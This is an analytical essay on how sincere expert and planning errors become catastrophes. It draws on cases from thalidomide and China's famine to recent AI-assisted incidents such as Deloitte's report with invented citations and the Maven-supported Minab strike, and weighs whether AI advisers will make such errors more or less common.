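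The run on LTCM fits Perrow's theory well. Borrowing and demands for collateral tied the fund so tightly to its lenders that losses forced it to sell instead of waiting for prices to recover. Chernobyl fits less well than its reputation suggests, because Soviet engineers had known about the fault in the rods for more than two years. The theory also barely applies to slow harms, such as those from a bad treatment. Perrow later wrote that only a few disasters are accidents of the kind he described and that most have organisational causes. The revised edition of Turner's book adds that complexity and coupling are hard to measure and may not be separate.

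Downer proposes another kind of unavoidable accident, the epistemic accident, which happens when engineers act on a well-founded but false belief. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had good reason to think that cracks in the fuselage would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and that any tear would stop at the edge of a small panel.

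According to Downer, such accidents are more likely in very new technology, and they tend to recur until engineers correct the belief, because every machine of the same design depends on it. Few of the main cases are this innocent, because in most of them someone had already published a warning or could have run a test.

### Safety research and AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition to AI. The AUC of the title, or area under the curve, is a common score for how accurately a model sorts cases. They argue that a high score, or a good result on a test of "alignment", describes a component, while safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around it. They identify six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned:

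- Organisations underestimate risk.
- Incentives reward growth and speed over safety.
- Permanent hurry uses up safety margins.
- Managers discourage bad news.
- Safe components can make an unsafe system.
- Designers push responsibility onto operators and users.

One of their examples is a program that helped choose which American patients should get extra care. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Black patients had spent less on treatment than white patients who were equally ill, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that this measure would cause it. This is an AI mistake under the definitions used here, and predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected it.

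The six lessons are better at explaining why organisations have accidents than why some accidents are so large. None of them is about how many people depend on a system or how long an error takes to correct. Kroll and colleagues also overstate their Chernobyl case when they write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators. Shteynberg's commission listed several violations, although it put much more weight on the reactor's design.

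They are right to reject a focus on models alone, and they accept that good components are necessary. But all five groups of cases involved a wrong working model, so neglecting the model would also be a mistake. They are less convincing when they set aside risks from hypothetical future systems, because engineers at Ignalina were also reasoning about an accident that had not yet happened.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had already drawn on some of the same disasters. It cites Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger as reasons to expect accidents at AI companies, which might leak a dangerous model or suppress their employees' concerns. Its argument is mainly about errors by the people who build AI, rather than sincere errors in the advice AI gives.

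### Thalidomide in Germany and the United States

Errors that stayed smaller help test these explanations. Thalidomide is an especially good test because the same drug had very different results in two countries. The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched it in 1957 as a safe sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* reports that nobody expected birth defects because tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic. Researchers had never studied its use in pregnancy, according to Global Health NOW.

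Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, most visibly in the arms and legs. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that a Grünenthal employee had given samples to his pregnant wife before the launch, and that their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956. Doctors in Germany and Australia took almost five more years to connect such births with the drug. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. By then it had harmed some 10,000 children worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*.

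In September 1960 the Merrell company applied for US approval of thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. Meanwhile a British doctor, Leslie Florence, reported numbness and cramps in patients who had taken the drug for months. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Merrell that it seemed to have known about this nerve damage without disclosing it. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, a Merrell executive telephoned her superior to complain that the letter was "somewhat libelous", but her superior backed her. The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus.

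Merrell withdrew its application four months after the German withdrawal. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number of affected American births at about 17. Some of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and others had received samples that Merrell gave doctors for testing. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany.

A reasonable guess is that Kelsey prevented a few thousand cases in the United States. The country had more than four times as many births as West Germany, so at the German rate it would have had about 11,000 affected babies. But Germany had the drug for four years. If Kelsey had approved it in late 1960, Americans would have had it for about a year before the German withdrawal.

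Kelsey had an advantage over her European colleagues because Merrell had to satisfy her before it could sell the drug, and her agency supported her when she said no. Her theory of the drug was no better than theirs. She was also lucky in her timing. If Merrell had applied in 1957, she would have had no reports of nerve damage to make her suspicious and might have had to wait years for the evidence from Europe.

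### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the 1918 flu virus, and health officials feared another pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began on 1 October, although the virus had not spread beyond the base.

Doctors soon reported Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most patients recover, in vaccinated people. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time the government suspended the programme on 16 December. The vaccine caused the syndrome in about one in 100,000 of them, or roughly 400 people, and the pandemic never came.

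Officials applied the programme to the whole country at once, which was one of the most dangerous features in the comparison. Open dissent did not stop it. Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, argued publicly for storing the doses until the virus reappeared. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, faulted officials for deciding more than they needed to so early. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited until the autumn to decide whether to use it.

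| | Thalidomide, West Germany | Thalidomide, United States | Swine flu vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong working model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback | Slow | Arrived from Europe before approval | Quick |
| Dissent | Open, but slow to have an effect | One reviewer could block the drug | Open, but overruled |
| People exposed | Very many | Few | More than 40 million |
| Correction time | About 4 years | Merrell never got approval | About 10 weeks |
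| Harm | More than 2,500 babies | About 17 babies | About 400 cases of paralysis |

The quick stop only partly explains why the swine flu programme did so little harm. The vaccine was also much less dangerous than thalidomide to each person who received it. If all of the roughly 218 million Americans had been vaccinated, the same rate would have meant about 2,200 cases of paralysis, five times as many as occurred but still far fewer than the number of thalidomide victims. The scale of the harm from thalidomide depended mostly on how many people were exposed.

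Even so few cases can show that a feature isn't necessary for a catastrophe, because one exception is enough. Chernobyl was a catastrophe without a long correction time, and front sleeping was one without silenced dissent. But these cases can't show how much each feature adds to the danger, partly because the main ones were chosen because they ended badly. There are also too few of them. Six features that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and the five main groups and these two tests cover only a handful.

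## How far a list of disasters supports a general claim

A list of disasters is a poor guide to how often planning goes wrong, because choosing cases that ended badly introduces selection bias. Suppose governments launch 1,000 large programmes, of which 500 silence their critics and ten end in catastrophe. A list of those ten leaves out the other 990, including at least 490 that silenced their critics.

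| | Programmes | Catastrophes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced their critics | 500 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Listened to their critics | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |

A historian who studies only the ten catastrophes correctly finds silenced critics in 80% of them. Nobody writes books about the other 990 programmes, but the historian would need to study those too to learn that silencing critics made a catastrophe four times as likely, and that 98.4% of the programmes that silenced critics still ended without one.

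Even with complete records, someone has to decide which programmes to count, which is known as the reference class problem. Mao's farm policy was one of thousands of national farm policies in the twentieth century, very few of which caused mass starvation. It was also one of a dozen or so communist drives to collectivise farming. Famine followed in the Soviet Union and China, but not in Hungary or East Germany. The rate of catastrophe is much higher in the smaller class, and we can't tell from the historical record which class an AI planner would belong to.

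### Two programmes that succeeded

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967, when it was still killing about two million a year, the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. At the 1967 rate, smallpox would have killed about 90 million people since 1980, twice the highest estimate for China's famine. This figure overstates the campaign's effect, because ordinary vaccination would have reduced deaths anyway.

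The smallpox campaign shared some features with the disasters. It applied one policy across the world, and some health workers in South Asia vaccinated people by force. But the rash is easy to recognise, so field workers soon knew whether they had stopped an outbreak. The planners also changed their policy. At first they tried to vaccinate at least 80% of each population, but after a trial in Nigeria they moved towards finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it.

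Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a well-intentioned mistake that scientists identified and governments acted to correct. American chemists developed them around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

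Countries have since phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, and Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the layer should return to its 1980 level by mid-century. The recovery is uneven. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

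### Calculating whether the air would burn

During the Second World War, physicists designing the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. A hot enough explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another, and the heat might set off the nitrogen next to them, and so on around the world. Nobody could test this safely, so the physicists had to calculate it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy from it faster than it loses energy as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent.

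Three of the physicists set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test. When they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed a dangerous value. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". At the most dangerous temperature, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

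Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds this analysis convincing but notes that it gives no probability estimate. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, as saying that ignition "is simply impossible". The physicists were right, but two of their leaders disagreed about how sure they had been.

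Scientists from the same laboratory got a later calculation badly wrong. The fuel in Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, was 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. The designers expected the lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but it reacted too. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on dangerous physics experiments, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted five. The blast trapped scientists in their bunkers, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

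### How often experts are wrong

A safety estimate can be no more reliable than the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose experts put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure applies only if their argument for safety is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure.

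The chance that an expert argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A flaw can also make a risk look larger than it is, but nearly any correction to an estimate of one in a billion would raise it. A second, independent argument for safety reduces the problem.

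Experts in politics and economics are often wrong. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts over about twenty years. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Those who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. According to Nate Silver's summary of the study, about 15% of the events the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not.

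These figures suggest that serious error is common among people who plan economies or advise on foreign policy. They would overstate how often bridge designers err, because bridge designers work with better theories and get clearer feedback.

### DeepMind's claim about human mistakes

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave AI mistakes out of their safety plan because they think standard safety practice has made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely". They add that this is partly because "severe harm is a very high bar", and define it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They expect the same of AI mistakes for two reasons. Where attackers are a danger, defences that can stop them should also stop accidents. Engineers already take precautions in settings such as industry, where accidents are the main danger.

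China's famine is the obvious test of this claim. It killed 16.5 to 45 million people, roughly 0.5–1.5% of the world's population at the time. Meng and colleagues estimate that famines killed about 70 million people in the whole twentieth century, so this famine accounts for roughly a quarter to two thirds of those deaths. Whether it refutes the claim depends on how large a harm must be to count as severe and on what counts as a mistake.

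| | If the famine was a mistake | If the famine was a structural harm |
|---|---|---|
| If tens of millions of deaths in one country are severe harm | "Extremely unlikely" is too strong | The claim survives, but planners have still caused severe harm |
| If they are not | The claim survives, but gives no reassurance about disasters of this size | The claim survives and has little to do with the famine |

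Most people would probably say that the famine, which killed 1% of the world's population, significantly harmed humanity. But it falls far short of a stricter standard, such as the 10% of the world's population that Grey and Segerie use.

A policy that a few people keep in force for years seems to fall between what Shah and colleagues call mistakes and what they call structural risks. They limit mistakes to short sequences of actions, and the famine policy lasted three years. They describe structural risks as harms that changing "one person's behaviour" would not have prevented. Mao could have prevented many of the deaths by cutting the grain quotas in the summer of 1959, so the famine doesn't fit that description well either.

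The claim is most convincing for organisations that practise safety engineering, such as airlines. Neither of the reasons given for it applied in Beijing in 1959, where nobody had tested the plan on a small scale and nobody outside the leadership could stop it. The claim therefore offers little reassurance about an AI system that helps to write national policy, unless someone tests that policy as carefully as engineers test an aircraft.

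### Averages, clean records and the number of decisions

The famine accounts for about 99% of the estimated deaths in the main cases, so the average death toll depends mostly on whether the famine is on the list. Including it raises the average from the tens of thousands to the millions.

Long periods without a disaster can be just as misleading. Suppose an error that kills 30 million people has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 300,000 deaths a year, yet about 60% of fifty-year periods would contain no such error. Someone looking back on one of those periods could easily conclude that planners had the problem under control. Raising the threshold for severe harm makes qualifying events rarer, so a period without one is weaker evidence of safety.

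The total number of errors depends as much on the number of decisions as on the rate of error. For example, if AI planners had a tenth of the error rate of human officials but made a hundred times as many decisions, they would make ten times as many errors.

| | Decisions a year | Chance of catastrophe per decision | Expected catastrophes per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
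| AI planners | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Such a count should include only decisions that could harm a great many people. A million answers about recipes add almost nothing to it, so the total number of questions people ask AI systems is a poor measure of the danger.

### Punished criticism and mixed motives

Meng and colleagues note that more than 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in non-market economies, such as China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. All three governments punished criticism. Amartya Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever struck a democracy with a relatively free press. In freer countries, the advice to lay babies on their front killed some 60,000 babies, about one five-hundredth as many people as China's Great Famine.

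The precedents for an AI adviser in an open country are therefore much smaller disasters than the precedents for one that serves a dictatorship. But open criticism protects people only if critics can detect the harm, and few doctors could detect the harm of putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

The planners' mixed motives weaken the comparison further. Most of the famine's victims died after the 1959 Lushan Conference, when the leaders were no longer acting in good faith. Counting only the earlier deaths would leave a toll in the millions at most. That count is probably too strict, since the later deaths would not have happened without the original error. Still, the famine is the largest disaster on the list and one of the least clear cases of sincere error. The clearest cases, in medicine, were far smaller.

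### From national to global harm

No sincere error has yet killed a large share of humanity. A national disaster differs from a global one in more than scale, because a country in trouble can get help from outside. China began importing large amounts of grain in 1961, and foreign analysts helped to uncover the fault in Chernobyl's control rods. To threaten everyone, an error would have to reach nearly every country, spread by itself, or set off a reaction such as a war.

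CFCs reached nearly every country, and they are probably the closest thing so far to a sincere error on a global scale. People used them for more than forty years before anyone discovered the danger. But the damage built up slowly, which gave governments time to act. A nuclear war could leave them no time. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm.

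Scientific research could produce something that spreads by itself. Shah and colleagues give the example of mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Shah and colleagues think an AI system might have developed mirror life without understanding the risk if scientists had not already published a warning. Biologists have sometimes paused their work in time to check whether it was safe. In 1974 a committee under Paul Berg asked for a pause in some gene-splicing experiments, and AI Impacts reports that researchers complied even though they disagreed about the danger. Berg later said the committee had overestimated the danger.

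Physicists have been less careful about how small a global risk needs to be. Before a new collider opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow, because if the risk were at their calculated limit, one catastrophe would be expected over those 50 million ten-year runs.

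Even for a single run, the limit allowed an expected 120 deaths. A second group described a limit of about one in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error", then withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it. Both groups also had theoretical arguments against strangelets, and physicists generally find those arguments convincing. But Kent calculated that to match existing radiation rules, the risk would have to be below about one in a quadrillion a year, even without counting future generations.

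The historical record understates the risk of global catastrophe, whereas a list of famous disasters overstates how often errors end in disaster. An error that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so any historian will find that none has ever happened. People survive near misses and can report them, so cases like Petrov's are better evidence about the risk than humanity's survival is.

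## Where AI systems already advise and plan

The historical cases are precedents for AI only if AI systems do the kind of work those experts and planners did, and AI systems already do some of it. How far an AI system's mistake can spread depends largely on which parts of the work people still do themselves.

| Role | What the AI system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Answers a question or recommends a course | Decides |
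| Planning | Draws up a whole plan | Approves or rejects it |
| Acting | Carries out the plan | May only watch |

An AI system can move from one role to the next without anyone changing a rule. Suppose an official receives five AI-drafted plans a day and spends an hour and a half on each. She finds a fault in one of the first twenty and none in the next two hundred, so her manager starts sending her fifty a day, which leaves her less than ten minutes for each. Officially she still approves every plan, but she will miss any fault that takes an hour to find. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this shift easier.

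The rate at which people reject or change a system's plans is a useful sign, but a rate near zero could mean either that the plans are excellent or that nobody is reading them properly. A manager could find out which by adding a few faulty plans and counting how many the reviewers catch.

In government, medicine and finance, the best-documented uses of AI are still mostly advisory. In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 public responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the results and found them almost the same as their own. In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health used an OpenAI model to warn clinicians about possible mistakes, while the clinicians decided what to do. In 2025 the two organisations reported on a study of almost 40,000 visits, in which clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and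 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not show a clear difference in how patients fared.

In late 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of AI in British finance. Firms said 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures are two years old, so they may well understate how much AI systems now do alone.

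### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a computer system. The system helps apply penalties to unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025.

Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department, DEWR, a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. According to letters and emails that DEWR later released, the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. It got the title of a real article by Terry Carney wrong and cited it for a point about system design that had little to do with the article's argument. Fortune (2025) reports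 that the original version also contained made-up quotations from a federal judge.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case about Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from people. Deloitte first described the errors to the department as poor transcription. It named AI as a likely cause in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, complained that Deloitte had never told her department, and asked it to return the final payment of A$97,587. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

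The AI system was only helping the consultants here, and both they and the department should have caught its mistakes before anyone acted on the report. The consultants did not check the references, and the department accepted the report without noticing the problem.

Deloitte says the corrections do not affect its findings, and Accounting Times quotes the department as agreeing. This may be true, since much of the work concerned the computer system itself. But Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that reached this conclusion. If a recommendation stays the same after one of its sources turns out not to exist, that source was not supporting it.

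Invented references are also among the easiest AI mistakes to find, because anyone can check whether a cited book exists. A mistake in the analysis of the code would have been much harder for an outsider to notice.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An AI mistake could have had far worse consequences during the American war with Iran in 2026. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which came from four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

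The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war".

The chatbot directly advised only one analyst. But the officers who prepared the boarding saw what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, so they had little reason to check it more closely than usual. They would have been more careful if the standard format had shown the chatbot's role. CNN also reported that the American military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

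Other outlets repeated the story, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but it still depends on CNN's anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, the false belief came from the AI system, and officials corrected it only at the last moment.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation by late November, so much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials.

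American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also did what the table above defines as planning. It identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated options for the attack, including which munitions to use.

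The pace of the strikes left little time to approve each target. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had split those targets and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Officers could have reviewed some targets before the war, but the pressure continued afterwards, and by 11 March US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

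The original error was in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data, which still labelled the school building as military. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that the school later had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink.

Several people could have corrected the record. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the investigation. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed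 the site before the launch. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

A military can make all these mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners, relying partly on outdated maps, mistook it for a Yugoslav military office. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people for the Minab strike.

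But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg did count over-reliance on Maven among the causes. Staff entered the school's record along with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Like the operators at Chernobyl, they seem to have misunderstood the machine they depended on.

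According to Torpey, a Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Both this and the officials' account can be true, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for something it was never meant to do. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies already, so a similar check was probably feasible earlier. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features.

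Nobody outside the investigation knows what part, if any, a language model played in the Minab strike. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government told a court it had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran. Neither report shows that a model selected the school or even processed its record. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that decision may have been only a quick approval.

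It is also doubtful that the strike was entirely a sincere error. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" because the Americans knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. An officer who trusted the database may have been sincerely mistaken, but a superior who ignored warnings about old data was closer to reckless.

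AI most likely contributed by speeding up targeting. If one target record in a thousand is wrong in this way and nobody catches it, a military that strikes ten targets a day will make such a mistake about once every hundred days, while one that strikes a thousand will make it about once a day. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing each target is now "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

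AI could in principle save civilians by checking targets more thoroughly than people can, but the early evidence is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia and found that harm to civilians increased after AI was introduced. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since other features of the campaign may also have changed.

China, like the United States, is pursuing military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for suppliers that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It found that the military was seeking AI for command, intelligence and targeting, among other tasks.

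### No catastrophe from sincere AI advice so far

No known catastrophe has come from sincere AI advice. The Minab strike killed about 156 people, but the main false belief behind it came from a human-made record. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship was a more direct example of AI error, but officials stopped the boarding.

The absence of such a catastrophe is only modestly reassuring, because governments and armies have used language models for serious work for just a few years. Doctors needed decades to discover that some standard treatments were killing patients. If an AI system helped write a harmful policy in 2025, the harm might not yet show up in any statistics.

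Even when the harm is visible, investigators may be unable to trace it to an AI system. The Australian department did not know that AI had helped write the citations in its report, and the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship had a document that looked like any other.

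## Reasons to expect fewer such errors with AI advisers

AI advice could also make such disasters rarer. An independent estimate of the 1958 harvest might have saved millions of people in China, and a summary of the first studies of babies' sleeping positions might have saved tens of thousands of babies. Current AI systems can do both kinds of work.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber makes one of the most ambitious cases for AI advisers, mainly as a way to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The argument depends on people turning to AI advisers they trust, and on the advisers deserving that trust by using reliable methods to find the truth. Their methods must also be similar enough for different advisers and users to trust one another's reasoning. Under these conditions, advisers to rival governments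 would all warn against a dangerous course of action, and each government would know that the others had received the same warning.

The same reasoning would apply to a grain quota. But Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, including that it may be too hard to check whether the advice is wise. This doubt is especially serious for national plans.

### Knowledge from other fields

Song Jian's team knew control theory but little about village families. A current language model is trained on texts about demography, farming and ecology as well as engineering. Given Song's projections, it would probably flag at once the assumption that fertility, which had halved in ten years, would stay at 3.0 for a century.

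Anyone can try this, but the result proves almost nothing, because the model has also learned from accounts of what happened next. Researchers call this problem lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that a model's training text often includes both the original news and later articles about its effects, so the model may only be recalling an outcome it appears to forecast. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures the advantage this gives with twelve small models, each trained on text up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. Models whose training data covered the outcome gained an extra 0.26 percentage points per standard deviation when predicting share returns from headlines.

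A fairer question is what an adviser could have known at the time.

| What the adviser needed to know | Could it have known? |
|---|---|
| 1958: crowded rice plants compete | Yes, from agronomy outside the Soviet tradition |
| 1958: sparrows eat insects as well as grain | Yes, Zhu Xi warned of it |
| 1958: the harvest was about 200 million tonnes | No, though low grain collection was a clue |
| 1979: fertility had already fallen by about half | Yes, roughly, from imperfect data |
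| 1979: many peasants would have nobody to support them | Yes, Liang Zhongtang warned of it |
| 2015: births would fall after the limit ended | No, though demographers doubted there would be a rebound |

Most of the objections were available, but an AI adviser might not have raised them. An adviser trained on what Chinese newspapers and scientists published in 1958 would have learned the mistaken claims that close planting worked and that Qian Xuesen had shown why. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that language models connect users with the people who wrote the training text, though users seem to be dealing only with a machine. If so, a model is a poor defence against an error that nearly all of those people share.

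Researchers could test this with a model trained only on text from before the outcome. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on text up to 1913 and mentions a family of others with cutoffs as late as 1946. A similar model with a cutoff in June 1958 could answer questions about close planting without hindsight. But keeping out later text is difficult, and one model trained on London writing from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Such models are also much weaker than the leading ones, so a bad answer from one would not show that a stronger adviser would have failed.

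### AI forecasts against expert forecasters

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of hindsight because everyone answers before the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 0.04.

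In spring 2026, the superforecasters still led the best AI system by 0.017 points, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of AI progress. By July, several systems had caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was still slightly behind overall, but the difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.41). It ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

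The human forecasts date from 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this weakness by giving people and AI systems the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. The last column converts the average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

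| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | About 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | About 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | About 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | About 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | About 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Almost 100% |

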